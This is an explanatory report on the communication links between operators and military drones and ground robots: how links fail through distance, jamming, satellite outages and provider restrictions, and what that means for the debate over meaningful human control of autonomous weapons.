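# Communication links to military drones and robots, and whether human control depends on them

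## What links an operator to a drone or robot, and what is human control?

Military drones and ground robots are aircraft and vehicles that carry no crew. Some are used only for surveillance, while others carry missiles, bombs or guns, or are little more than an explosive charge with a motor and a camera. A person usually steers the machine from a distance, perhaps from a trench a few kilometres away or a base on another continent. Everything that person learns about the scene and does there passes through a communication link, which carries commands to the machine and brings video and status data back. Terrain, weather and distance weaken links, and enemies attack them, often by jamming, which means overpowering a radio signal at the receiver with a stronger one.

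Since 2013, governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued over how much control people must keep over weapons that can strike targets by themselves. The communication link matters to that argument because when an armed machine loses contact, no one can correct what it does next.

### One strike along the link

A pilot and a sensor operator fly a large armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper from a ground station, often thousands of kilometres away. When the camera under its nose films a road, the aircraft compresses and encrypts the video and transmits it to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station, and the picture appears on the crew's screens. Along with the video, the aircraft sends its position, height, speed, fuel level, the state of its weapons and the direction in which the camera points.

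The sensor operator notices a truck and sends commands that zoom the camera and hold it on the vehicle. The crew compare what they see with intelligence reports and ask a commander for permission to attack, usually over separate voice and text channels. Once they have permission, the sensor operator points a laser at the truck and the pilot sends the command that releases a missile, which steers towards the reflected laser light. While the missile flies, the crew can still divert it to empty ground by moving the laser spot. Afterwards the same camera shows them what they hit.

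The operator sends commands for flight, camera, laser and weapon, and receives video and status data. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Live video needs far more of it than steering commands do, so a weak link may still carry an order to fire when it can no longer carry video clear enough to justify firing. Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and the operator seeing it, or between a command and its execution. In a strike, the two delays add up. If a child runs towards the truck, the crew see the child late, and their command to move the laser arrives later still.

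A lost link is one that has failed to carry commands to the machine, or data back to the operator, for longer than a set time. A link can also be slow, low in bandwidth or intermittent without being lost. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists constrained bandwidth, latency and unstable signals among the difficulties a surgical robot would face if an army moved it from a civilian hospital to a military one.

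### Kinds of link

The simplest link is direct radio between the controller and the machine. It has little delay, but the frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth limit its reach. A relay, such as a mast, a vehicle or a second drone, can pass the signal past the obstacle. Each relay adds some delay and another piece of equipment that can fail.

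Satellite links work across continents, with a delay that depends on the satellite's orbit. A geostationary satellite stays about 36,000 kilometres above the same point on the equator. A radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to it and back down, so a picture from the drone and the operator's response spend about half a second in transit, not counting the time needed to process the signals and decide what to do. Satellites a few hundred kilometres up avoid most of that delay.

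A fibre-optic link uses light instead of radio. The drone or robot unwinds a thin glass thread from a spool as it moves, and the thread carries sharp video with almost no latency. Radio jamming does not affect the link, but the machine can travel only as far as the thread reaches, and the thread can snag or snap.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) defines a weapon system as the munition together with the platform that launches it, the sensor, the targeting process and any communication links that the attack requires. By that definition, a remotely flown drone that has lost its link is an incomplete weapon system.

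### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, which they call the targeting cycle or the kill chain. Frank Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, lists them as finding (noticing something that may be a target), fixing (establishing where it is), tracking (following it as it moves), selecting (deciding to strike it), engaging (applying force to it) and assessing the effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and engaging the "critical functions", and most of the dispute about autonomous weapons concerns those two.

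Boulanin and Verbruggen write in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that autonomy is generally understood as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with its surroundings. Because autonomy applies to tasks, a machine can have it for some steps and lack it for others. Sauer gives the example of a drone that flies by itself between waypoints, which does part of the work of finding a target while a person may still do everything else. An autonomous weapon completes the whole targeting cycle. The United States Department of Defense similarly asks whether a system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, a test that Hepworth and colleagues call the most commonly cited one.

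Three arrangements recur in the debate, and they divide the steps between person and machine as follows.

| Step | Remote control | Supervised operation | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, on video; the machine may fly the search route | Machine | Machine |
| Fix | Person, with the machine's position data | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Person, or software that the person has set on the target | Machine | Machine |
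| Select | Person | Machine, while a person watches and can veto | Machine, within limits that people set earlier |
| Engage | Person | Machine, while a person watches and can stop it | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person and machine | Machine, or a person later from other sources |

The arrangements place different demands on a link. Remote control needs a constant two-way link. Supervised operation needs a link that carries enough data for the supervisor to follow events and one short order, "stop", back to the weapon. A fully autonomous weapon needs no link after activation. If the supervisor of a supervised weapon loses contact with it, the weapon becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have made it cease fire when that happens.

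Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2015 that the drones then in the news were remotely piloted, with relatively little automation, and that a person controlled any use of weapons at all times. Supervised operation was then used mainly for defence against incoming missiles and shells. Sauer names Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire on such threats without human input, and the Patriot missile system. Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed existing weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and found that most of those able to acquire and engage targets by themselves were defensive systems of this sort. People supervised these systems, which were meant to fire autonomously only when a human would not have time to respond.

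The exception in their survey was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until a target appears. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar emitters and, according to Sauer, selects and engages targets without supervision. People still decide in advance how long the weapon may loiter, over what area, and what category of target it may attack, but they do not choose the particular target. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

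A 2017 survey is weak evidence about today's battlefield. Activists cited in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not on a wide scale. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people took part in a given attack, so outsiders often cannot check such claims.

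Some weapons also don't fit neatly into one column. Many newer drones have a target lock, which is onboard guidance that tracks a target a person has already chosen and completes the attack, even without a link. Other weapons require a human click but leave the person little to decide. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), a response to a draft from the UN talks, backed wording that treats a weapon as autonomous if it needs only nominal human input after activation. The organisation feared that states could otherwise find a loophole in the definition.

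Some governments tried early on to exempt systems like Phalanx by calling them "automatic". Sauer objects that engineers have no agreed boundary between automatic and autonomous, and that a machine doesn't need artificial intelligence to select and engage targets, since missile defences did so for decades without machine learning. Newer techniques such as computer vision let armed forces use the same autonomy far more widely. One large attraction is that such a weapon no longer needs constant contact with its operator. It emits fewer signals for an enemy to detect, can keep working if communications are disrupted, and avoids the delay between a remote operator's command and the machine's response. Sauer thinks this gain in speed is arguably the main motive.

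### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

People most often use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such weapons might lack. Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a London-based non-governmental organisation. A year later, the idea was a major theme at the first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

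The idea of meaningful human control rests on two premises, according to *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise is the reason for the word "meaningful", which Roff and Moyes concede is mainly a placeholder for something states have yet to define.

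Horowitz and Scharre warned that this vagueness could reduce the phrase to a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. They found that its users disagreed about its purpose. Some see it as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps armed forces obey the existing laws of war. Others want it to be an additional rule, so that a weapon able to comply with every existing law would still be illegal if people lacked meaningful control over it. Three worries lie behind the phrase. If a malfunctioning weapon picks the wrong target, nobody might be held responsible. People may hand over moral judgements that they ought to make themselves, such as weighing civilian deaths against military gain. And a weapon that fails may strike many wrong targets before anyone can stop it.

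From statements by the concept's advocates and from the way armed forces use existing weapons, Horowitz and Scharre derived three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

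The list does not require the operator to see the target directly or to be able to call the weapon back. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that fits weapons already in service. As an example of meaningful human control, they give a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and processors, and computers then guide the missile to its target.

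Roff and Moyes ask for somewhat more. They call for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and for the user to have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context. They also require accountability, timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Later intervention may come from a person or from another system or process, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An onboard mechanism that aborts an attack might therefore meet part of the requirement without a link, though it could not supply a person's fresh judgement of the scene.

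Diplomats have since changed the wording. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its working draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). Its final report of September 2026 has "control and human judgement" instead. Israel's delegate welcomed the new order because the older phrase invited people to read it as a demand for ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the final wording does not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch had argued in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the substance matters more than the term. The talks continue until 2028,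 and campaigners and many researchers still use the term "meaningful human control".

### Control by design and control in use

People can exercise control both before and during a weapon's use. Control by design consists of limits built into the weapon before use, such as which targets it can attack, where it can operate and how long it can run. Control in use is what commanders and operators decide and do when they deploy, watch and stop the weapon. At both stages, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) looks for an understanding of the situation and options to intervene.

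Another common scheme sorts control measures by what they act on. UNIDIR's *Human Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through interaction between person and machine during use. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study with the ICRC, likewise starts from limits on targets and on the place of use, as ways to offset the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. Only interaction during use needs a link. A programmer can restrict a weapon to radar emitters months before a war. A commander can keep it out of a town by choosing where to launch it, which is a form of control in use that requires no signal to the weapon.

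Experts disagree about how far the earlier kind of control can replace the later kind. Peter Asaro, speaking for a group of scholars who work on robot arms control, welcomed the distinction but insisted that ultimate responsibility for force lies in the specific context of its use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further, arguing that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for the user's control at the point of use, including during a specific attack. Sauer holds that no single standard fits every case, and that a frigate's missile defence may need less human involvement in the moment than a tank gun in a city.

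### Two separate questions

Whether human control depends on the link is therefore two questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

Whether human control requires a reliable link depends on what control means. If it means that a person can change or stop an attack until the last moment, a weapon that is out of contact is not under human control. If a well-informed decision at launch and tight limits on the weapon can be enough, the link may not be necessary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group asked governments in 2025 whether, in certain systems or situations, people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

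The other question is whether a reliable link is enough for human control. Even with perfect video and an instant "stop" command, the operator may not understand the picture, may not have time to think, or may only approve what a computer proposes.

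## How and how often do the links fail?

A radio link fails when the receiver can no longer distinguish its signal from everything else that reaches the antenna. Distance, obstacles and jamming can all cause this. Satellite links can also fail because the company or government that runs the network stops carrying the traffic. Several of these causes tend to break the link in the last seconds before impact, when an operator who has seen a mistake would most need it.

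### Distance, terrain and buildings

Radio waves spread out as they travel. In free space, with nothing to block or reflect them, twice the distance leaves a quarter of the power at the receiver. Over land the curve of the earth often sets the limit sooner. The radio horizon is the greatest distance at which two antennas still have a clear path between them over smooth ground:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

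Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Geometry alone would give a factor of 3.57, but the lower atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach somewhat further than a straight line would.

An operator with a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres out to about 54 km. If the drone drops to 1 metre, the range falls to about 17 km. A drone attacking a truck has to come down to the truck's height, so an operator 30 km away who ordered the dive would lose the link when the drone was about 17 metres up.

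Ridges, woods and rows of houses block radio signals well before the horizon does. Between buildings, the signal bounces off walls and the reflected copies can cancel each other out, so the picture breaks up and returns as the machine moves a metre or two. These problems are worst for ground robots, because their antennas sit only a metre or two above the road and they cannot climb to regain contact.

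An airborne relay solves much of the problem. From 300 metres up, it has a clear path to a drone about 75 km away and 1 metre above smooth ground. Russian forces have used mesh radio, in which drones relay the control signal to one another, to attack a passenger train in Zhytomyr, some 140 km from Kyiv, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026). Ukrainian pilots also use mesh networks, but the equipment is expensive and the video often lags significantly, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal article from November 2026.

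### Jamming

A jammer does not have to be powerful if it is close to the drone. Suppose an operator stands at 0 km and a jammer at 11 km, next to the target, with equally strong transmitters and free space between them. The drone flies from the operator towards the target. Because power falls with the square of distance, the jammer's signal at the drone, compared with the operator's, is

(distance to the operator ÷ distance to the jammer)²

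When the drone is 5 km from the operator and 6 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is (5 ÷ 6)², or about 0.7, times as strong as the operator's. When the drone is 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is (10 ÷ 1)², or 100, times as strong.

| Position of the drone | Jammer compared with the operator's commands, at the drone | Jammer compared with the drone's video, at the operator |
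|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5.5 km | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 km | 7 | 0.5 |
| 10 km | 100 | 0.8 |
| 10.5 km | 441 | 0.9 |

The last column rises more slowly because the video travels from the drone to a receiver that stays 11 km from the jammer. In this simple case, the operator may still have a usable picture after the drone stops receiving commands, and could watch the drone close in on a target they no longer want to hit.

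Links differ in how much interference they tolerate. Some spread their signal over many frequencies and still work when the jammer's signal is far stronger than the operator's. Even a large increase in tolerance adds only modest range. A link that holds until the jammer's signal is 10 times stronger fails at about 8.4 km, while one that holds until it is 1,000 times stronger fails at about 10.7 km, some 340 metres short of the target. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that remaining distance in about 12 seconds.

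Hills, directional antennas and unequal transmitters change these numbers, and a jammer may be along the route instead of at its end. But defenders tend to put jammers beside whatever they want to protect, and the link then tends to fail just before the strike. In November 2024, the Christian Science Monitor described jammers as creating a protective dome around their location. Armies had once kept them for their most valuable equipment, but by then they were common in trenches.

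Soldiers' accounts fit the calculation. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before they hit the target. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which summarised the interview, attributes this to Russian electronic warfare and the way manufacturers build many of the drones. Zhluktenko did not say how often it happens as a share of flights.

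Numbers for Ukrainian losses are scarce. The best-known is a May 2023 estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, two British military analysts, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They gave it while discussing Russian jamming, but did not separate the drones lost to jamming from those that crashed or were shot down. Later reporting has been vaguer. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a syndicated news report from the fourth year of the full-scale war, describes jamming as ubiquitous on the front lines and the drones that fall before reaching a target as "countless". By then Russia and Ukraine were each building several million drones a year, so a monthly figure from 2023 would be of little use even if it had been exact.

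The two armies' investments are better evidence that the problem is large. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that since at least mid-2023 Russia and Ukraine had focused increasingly on drones that can lock on to a target by camera. Ukraine did so partly because its drones were losing their operators' signal and failing to reach their targets. After his unit struck a tank with such a drone, a soldier in Ukraine's 58th brigade said they could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

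### Satellite links and steep dives

A satellite link avoids the horizon problem, since the satellite is overhead. It is also hard to jam, because the terminal's antenna points a narrow beam at the sky and jammers on the ground are mostly outside it. Most of the fighting over satellite links in Ukraine concerns Starlink, the commercial internet service of the American company SpaceX, and Starshield, its military version. The Reuters explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* (October 2026) calls Starshield receivers largely impervious to radio jamming.

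Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in June that a Russian system, the Volna Kupol Garant, could jam Starlink over some 20 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 2.5 km. Russian forces have reportedly placed these systems along supply routes. In theory, a drone that flew into the circle would lose contact with its operator and might crash, but Euromaidan Press gives no case in which that happened.

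The same narrow beam also creates a weakness. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone from Perennial Autonomy, communicates with its operator through an onboard Starlink terminal. Zhluktenko told Business Insider that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes turn the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, a Spanish summary of the interview, repeats the point. The link can therefore fail without any enemy action. The drone dives to attack, so here too the operator may lose contact at the end of the flight, and the Hornet relies on target lock to finish the attack. Neither summary gives the share of dives that break the link, or how long the breaks last.

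### Outages

Satellite services also fail without being attacked. Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, including for Ukrainian units at the front. SpaceX blamed its own software. Another global outage in August left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for nearly an hour during an experiment, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Those boats were experimental and not under fire, but losing contact with armed boats near an enemy coast for an hour would be more serious.

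In Navy tests that April, the network had trouble carrying all the data when several vehicles used Starlink at once, and the connections became patchy. Testing one robot on a quiet network may therefore teach an army little about how the link will behave when forty robots send video at the same time. Another series of tests was also interrupted before the August outage, and nobody has established why.

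### When the provider restricts the service

In 2026 both armies in Ukraine lost links because of decisions made far from the battlefield. Ukrainska Pravda reported that Russian developers had begun fitting Starlink terminals to their drones in large numbers, which let cheap Molniya drones hit targets up to 50 km from the front. On 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) soon judged that the block was weakening Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines.

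Ukraine's short-range drones mostly use ordinary radio, but its mid-range drones, which attack supply lines and depots behind the Russian front, depend heavily on Starshield. Overnight on 13–14 October, without warning, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved faster than about 160 km/h (100 mph). Troops had to cancel missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The satellites and terminals were working, but the network had stopped serving terminals above that speed.

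A Ukrainian commander named Oleh told the New York Times that his troops lost drones worth more than $1 million when the video feeds stopped on the way to Russian targets. The disruption also halted attacks for three days, according to NDTV's summary of the interview, *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*. The dollar figure is one commander's estimate and does not include the number of aircraft lost. The only reported durations for the dropouts come from the Telegraph, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Starshield Restrictions Disrupt Ukrainian Drone Strikes as Musk Points to Pentagon* (2026), which says the connection dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at a time. A drone flying at 160 km/h covers roughly 450 to 900 metres in that time.

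On 24 October Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) recorded stable connections at more than 400 km/h and declared the service restored. Ukrainian units say the speed cap returned on 10 November, and President Zelensky confirmed it two days later (Kyiv Independent, *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says*). At first he described a limit along the whole front line and in Russian-occupied areas. By 27 November a senior member of the Ukrainian military said that it applied only over occupied territory (Kyiv Independent, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Another military source described extremely high drone losses on some missions but again gave no figures. On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said that speed limits on Starlink were still in place (UA.News, *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits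 for Starlink in Ukraine*).

Under the speed cap, pilots who fly slowly stay connected but give Russian air defences more time to shoot. Those who fly fast may lose contact, and a drone that cruises just below the limit may exceed it when it dives. Pilots interviewed for the Wall Street Journal article said they sometimes reached 125 miles an hour without trouble, but at other times lost the connection at low speed. One of them, with the call sign Loza, said his unit now often needs more drones for each target because it loses so many to connection failures or Russian fire. He did not say how many it lost to each.

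Nobody has accepted responsibility for the cap on Starshield. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said on 24 October that the company had throttled Starlink in Ukraine (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*, 2026), but he said the US government controls Starshield. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave it personally. In November UNN's *After the latest Starshield outages, the speed restriction remains in place* (2026) cited an Axios report in which SpaceX denied changing anything.

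Neither of them belongs to the Ukrainian chain of command, which matters more for human control than which of them gave the order. Even if a commander trains the crew, approves the target and buys a link that resists jamming, someone in another country can cut the crew's contact with an armed drone in mid-flight. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) identifies the same vulnerability. The alternatives are poor for now. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. European satellite networks are much smaller than Starlink, and their terminals cost more. The Israeli provider HiSKY works even inside Russia, but missions that use it need specialists on hand. Many Ukrainian drones would also have to go back to the manufacturer before they could use another system.

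### Fibre-optic drones

Fibre is the main way to keep the link where jamming is heavy. Robert Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, a London defence institute, calls the conversion of an off-the-shelf drone to fibre cheap and effective. Such drones also keep their signal behind barriers that would block line-of-sight radio, so a pilot can fly one behind a hill or down to the ground and still have a picture at the moment of impact. That makes fibre unusually good for human control, because the link holds in the last seconds before impact, when radio is least reliable.

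An optical fibre link adds weight to the drone. Coated glass fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 km weighs about 0.7 kg and 20 km about 1.4 kg, excluding the spool. A small attack drone can lift only a few kilograms in all, so each extra kilometre of fibre leaves less capacity for battery or explosive. The fibre's length also limits the total distance the drone can fly, so going round a wood or searching along a road reduces how far away a target it can reach.

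The thread may also snag, since it lies across miles of countryside. Tollast says that units often send two or three drones on each mission, which gives them a backup and a better view of the target. Broken threads are presumably one reason for the backup, but he doesn't say how often threads break.

A radio link can recover if the jamming stops or the drone flies out of the jammed area, but a snapped fibre permanently cuts the operator off unless the drone also carries a radio. Both armies use fibre more and more, but it has not replaced radio. The Wall Street Journal article still described Ukraine's short-range drones in November 2026 as mostly radio-controlled, with some on fibre.

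### Takeover by an opponent

An opponent could also try to hijack a drone by sending it commands. This is much harder than jamming, which only takes noise, because the drone has to accept the commands as its operator's. Military links normally prevent that with encryption, which hides what the messages say, and authentication, which lets the drone reject any command that lacks the right digital key. A hijacker would need to obtain the key or find a flaw in the software.

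Listening in is easier, especially on cheap drones that send their video unencrypted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes images that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera. The Russians could watch the attack, but the footage does not show that they could steer the drone. People sometimes retell reports of intercepted video as stories of hijacked drones, but there is far less public evidence of anyone seizing an armed drone in combat than there is of jamming. An enemy who did seize one would replace its operator, so a person would still control the weapon.

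### Ground robots and the Uran-9

The most often cited case involving an armed ground robot is the Uran-9, a 12-tonne Russian vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles, which Russia tested in Syria. According to widely repeated figures, its operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. According to the same accounts, the control range was 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, while the army had expected several kilometres.

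These figures come from a Russian military researcher's 2018 conference talk, which reached English-speaking readers through defence blogs. They carry some weight because a researcher inside the Russian system had little reason to invent failures of a Russian robot. But no test report is public, and the accounts don't include the number of hours or missions over which the 19 failures occurred. The short losses of control might be tolerable if all 19 were spread over several months, but 19 in a week of driving would be a disaster.

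*Robotic Combat Developments* (Tanner, 2019), a set of slides by an engineer at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, similarly lists loss of communications and control among the lessons of the Uran-9's wartime use, along with vulnerability to electronic warfare and significant delays after operators gave the command to fire. The slides give no counts, durations or control range, and Tanner was working from other people's accounts, so they do not independently confirm the figures. Tanner also reports faults that a perfect link would not have fixed, namely that the robot's sensors could not spot enemies beyond about 2 km and that both sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving.

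Russia continued to use the Uran-9. Its Defence Ministry announced that the robot had taken part in the Zapad-2021 exercise, where it destroyed mock targets 3 to 5 km away, according to Kommersant's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021). That distance is the range of the weapons, and the ministry did not say in the announcement how far the operators were from the robot or whether anyone jammed it.

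A newer Russian machine seems to have had the same trouble. The Shturm is an uncrewed assault tank that a crew steers by radio from a second vehicle up to about 3 km away. During the Tsentr-2026 exercise, in the autumn of 2026, it repeatedly lost that link, and the organisers put a human driver inside for the demonstration to President Putin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's uncrewed robot tank fails during debut military display* (2026). The driver then got it stuck in a ditch. The story rests on a single post by Defense Blog, a military news site. One Russian armour expert quoted there objected that the command vehicle has to stay in direct line of sight, which is awkward for a tank meant to fight between city buildings.

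Ukraine now uses ground robots on a far larger scale, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Its forces recorded 31,398 such missions in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The rate of link failure on these missions can't be calculated, because there is no matching count of how many robots lost contact on the way.

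### What wartime figures cannot show

A pilot whose screen goes blank usually does not know why. An enemy or friendly jammer may have blocked the signal, but the drone may also have flown behind a house, run out of battery or been shot. The wreck generally lies on the enemy's side of the front, so nobody examines it. Any count of losses to electronic warfare therefore includes a good deal of guesswork by tired, busy operators. Electronic warfare also disrupts satellite navigation, so a drone may get lost while its link to the operator still works.

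The people who supply the figures also have a stake in them. Ukraine wants the speed cap lifted and has reason to stress the damage, manufacturers of target lock benefit from reports of jamming, and Russian state media are glad to publicise Ukrainian failures. These interests don't make the accounts false. Named officials and several news organisations with their own military sources have confirmed the speed cap, but the extent of the losses it caused is not well established.

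Figures also go out of date quickly. One side changes frequencies and the other adapts its jammers, so a loss rate measured in spring may be wrong by autumn. A rate from a heavily jammed stretch of the front is a poor guide to a quiet one, or to a war between other armies.

To judge how much control people keep, one would need to know how often the link fails between the decision to attack and the impact, and for how long. Even accurate loss figures would not show this. They would leave out a drone that lost its link but still hit using target lock, although nobody could have called it back, and they would include a drone shot down with its video running, although its operator was in control throughout. The armies may have data on link failures during attacks, since operators' screens can be recorded, but they have not published it.

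## How good must a link be for a person to steer and aim through it?

A link can stay up throughout an attack and still be too slow, or carry images too coarse, for the operator to aim or recognise a target. How good it has to be depends on the task. Someone driving a robot needs a steady stream of up-to-date images, while someone approving a target may need a single very sharp one. An order to stop needs almost no bandwidth but has to arrive in time.

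### Four measures of link quality

Civil aviation has well-developed terms for link quality because regulators want remotely piloted aircraft to share the sky with airliners. In its *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority quotes four measures from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. All four describe a transaction, meaning one complete exchange over the link, such as a command and the aircraft's confirmation.

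- Transaction time is the longest an exchange may take before the person who started it should switch to another procedure.
- Continuity is the probability that an exchange finishes within that time, given that the link was working when it began.
- Availability is the probability that the operator can start an exchange when they need to.
- Integrity concerns errors that nobody detects. JARUS defines it as the probability that a completed exchange contains at least one, so a lower number is better.

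Suppose a pilot wants to abort an attack. With poor availability the pilot can't send the command, and with poor continuity the exchange begins but breaks off. If the transaction time is too long, the command arrives after impact. If integrity is poor, the aircraft may receive a different command from the one the pilot sent.

Improving one measure of a link's quality can worsen another. The CAA proposed to accept TCP/IP, the standard internet protocols, as adequate protection against undetected errors on lower-risk flights. TCP detects damaged or missing data and sends them again, which takes time. The delay may be worthwhile for an abort command, but a video frame that arrives a second late is of little use to someone who is steering.

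The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the worldwide standards. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), due to apply from 26 November 2026, requires a link good enough for the pilot to manage the flight safely and in time, but sets no numerical limits for these measures. Its definition of an interruption includes a link that still delivers data but with too much delay or too many errors. If an interruption outlasts a set "decision time", the aircraft enters the lost-link state. ICAO also forbids providers from intentionally cutting the link without the pilot's explicit consent. That would seem to rule out the Starshield speed cap, but the civil rules do not bind military aircraft.

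ICAO's expert panel is still developing initial values for how well a link must perform in specific situations, especially flights over the high seas, according to Diotalevi (2026) in *Report of the IFATCA Representative*. Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers on the panel, warns that delay on the link may force controllers to keep drones further from other aircraft, particularly around airports.

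Civil values concern flying the aircraft, so even a complete set would cover only part of what an armed drone needs. In its contribution to ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023), ICAO notes that managing the flight takes modest bandwidth, while many applications need much more for the data their equipment collects. A link could therefore pass every civil test without carrying a picture good enough for choosing a target.

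### Why an average misleads

A link that works for 99% of a 20-minute mission is down for 12 seconds, but the percentage doesn't show whether those seconds come all at once or in many short gaps. A ground robot driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) would travel 180 metres during a single 12-second outage, but only 1.5 metres during a gap of a tenth of a second.

| Pattern of failure over 20 minutes | Time the link works | Distance driven during each gap |
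|---|---|---|
| 120 gaps of 0.1 seconds | 99% | 1.5 m |
| 12 gaps of 1 second | 99% | 15 m |
| 1 gap of 12 seconds | 99% | 180 m |

An operator might barely notice the first pattern, but the last could crash the robot into a wall. ICAO's planned performance requirements therefore include a maximum length for interruptions as well as the four measures.

A limit on the length of an interruption doesn't specify when it can happen. Links tend to fail near the target, so a flight with 99% availability can have no link from the start of the final dive to impact. A single 12-second gap falling at random in the 20 minutes would have only about a 1% chance of touching the last 12 seconds of the flight. An army that wants to know whether its operators can call off a strike should measure how often the link works between approval and impact, not over the whole flight.

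### How people steer and aim under delay

In the early 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people grasp and move objects using a simple remote hand with delays of up to about three seconds. The operators soon stopped trying to steer continuously and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one.

An operator who keeps correcting while waiting for an up-to-date picture will correct the same error several times and overshoot. Moving and then waiting for the picture avoids this, but it is slow. With a delay of 3 seconds, a task that takes eight separate movements includes about 24 seconds of waiting. That is often acceptable for a bomb-disposal robot. But a winged drone cannot stop in the air to wait, and a moving target will have changed position by the time the next picture arrives.

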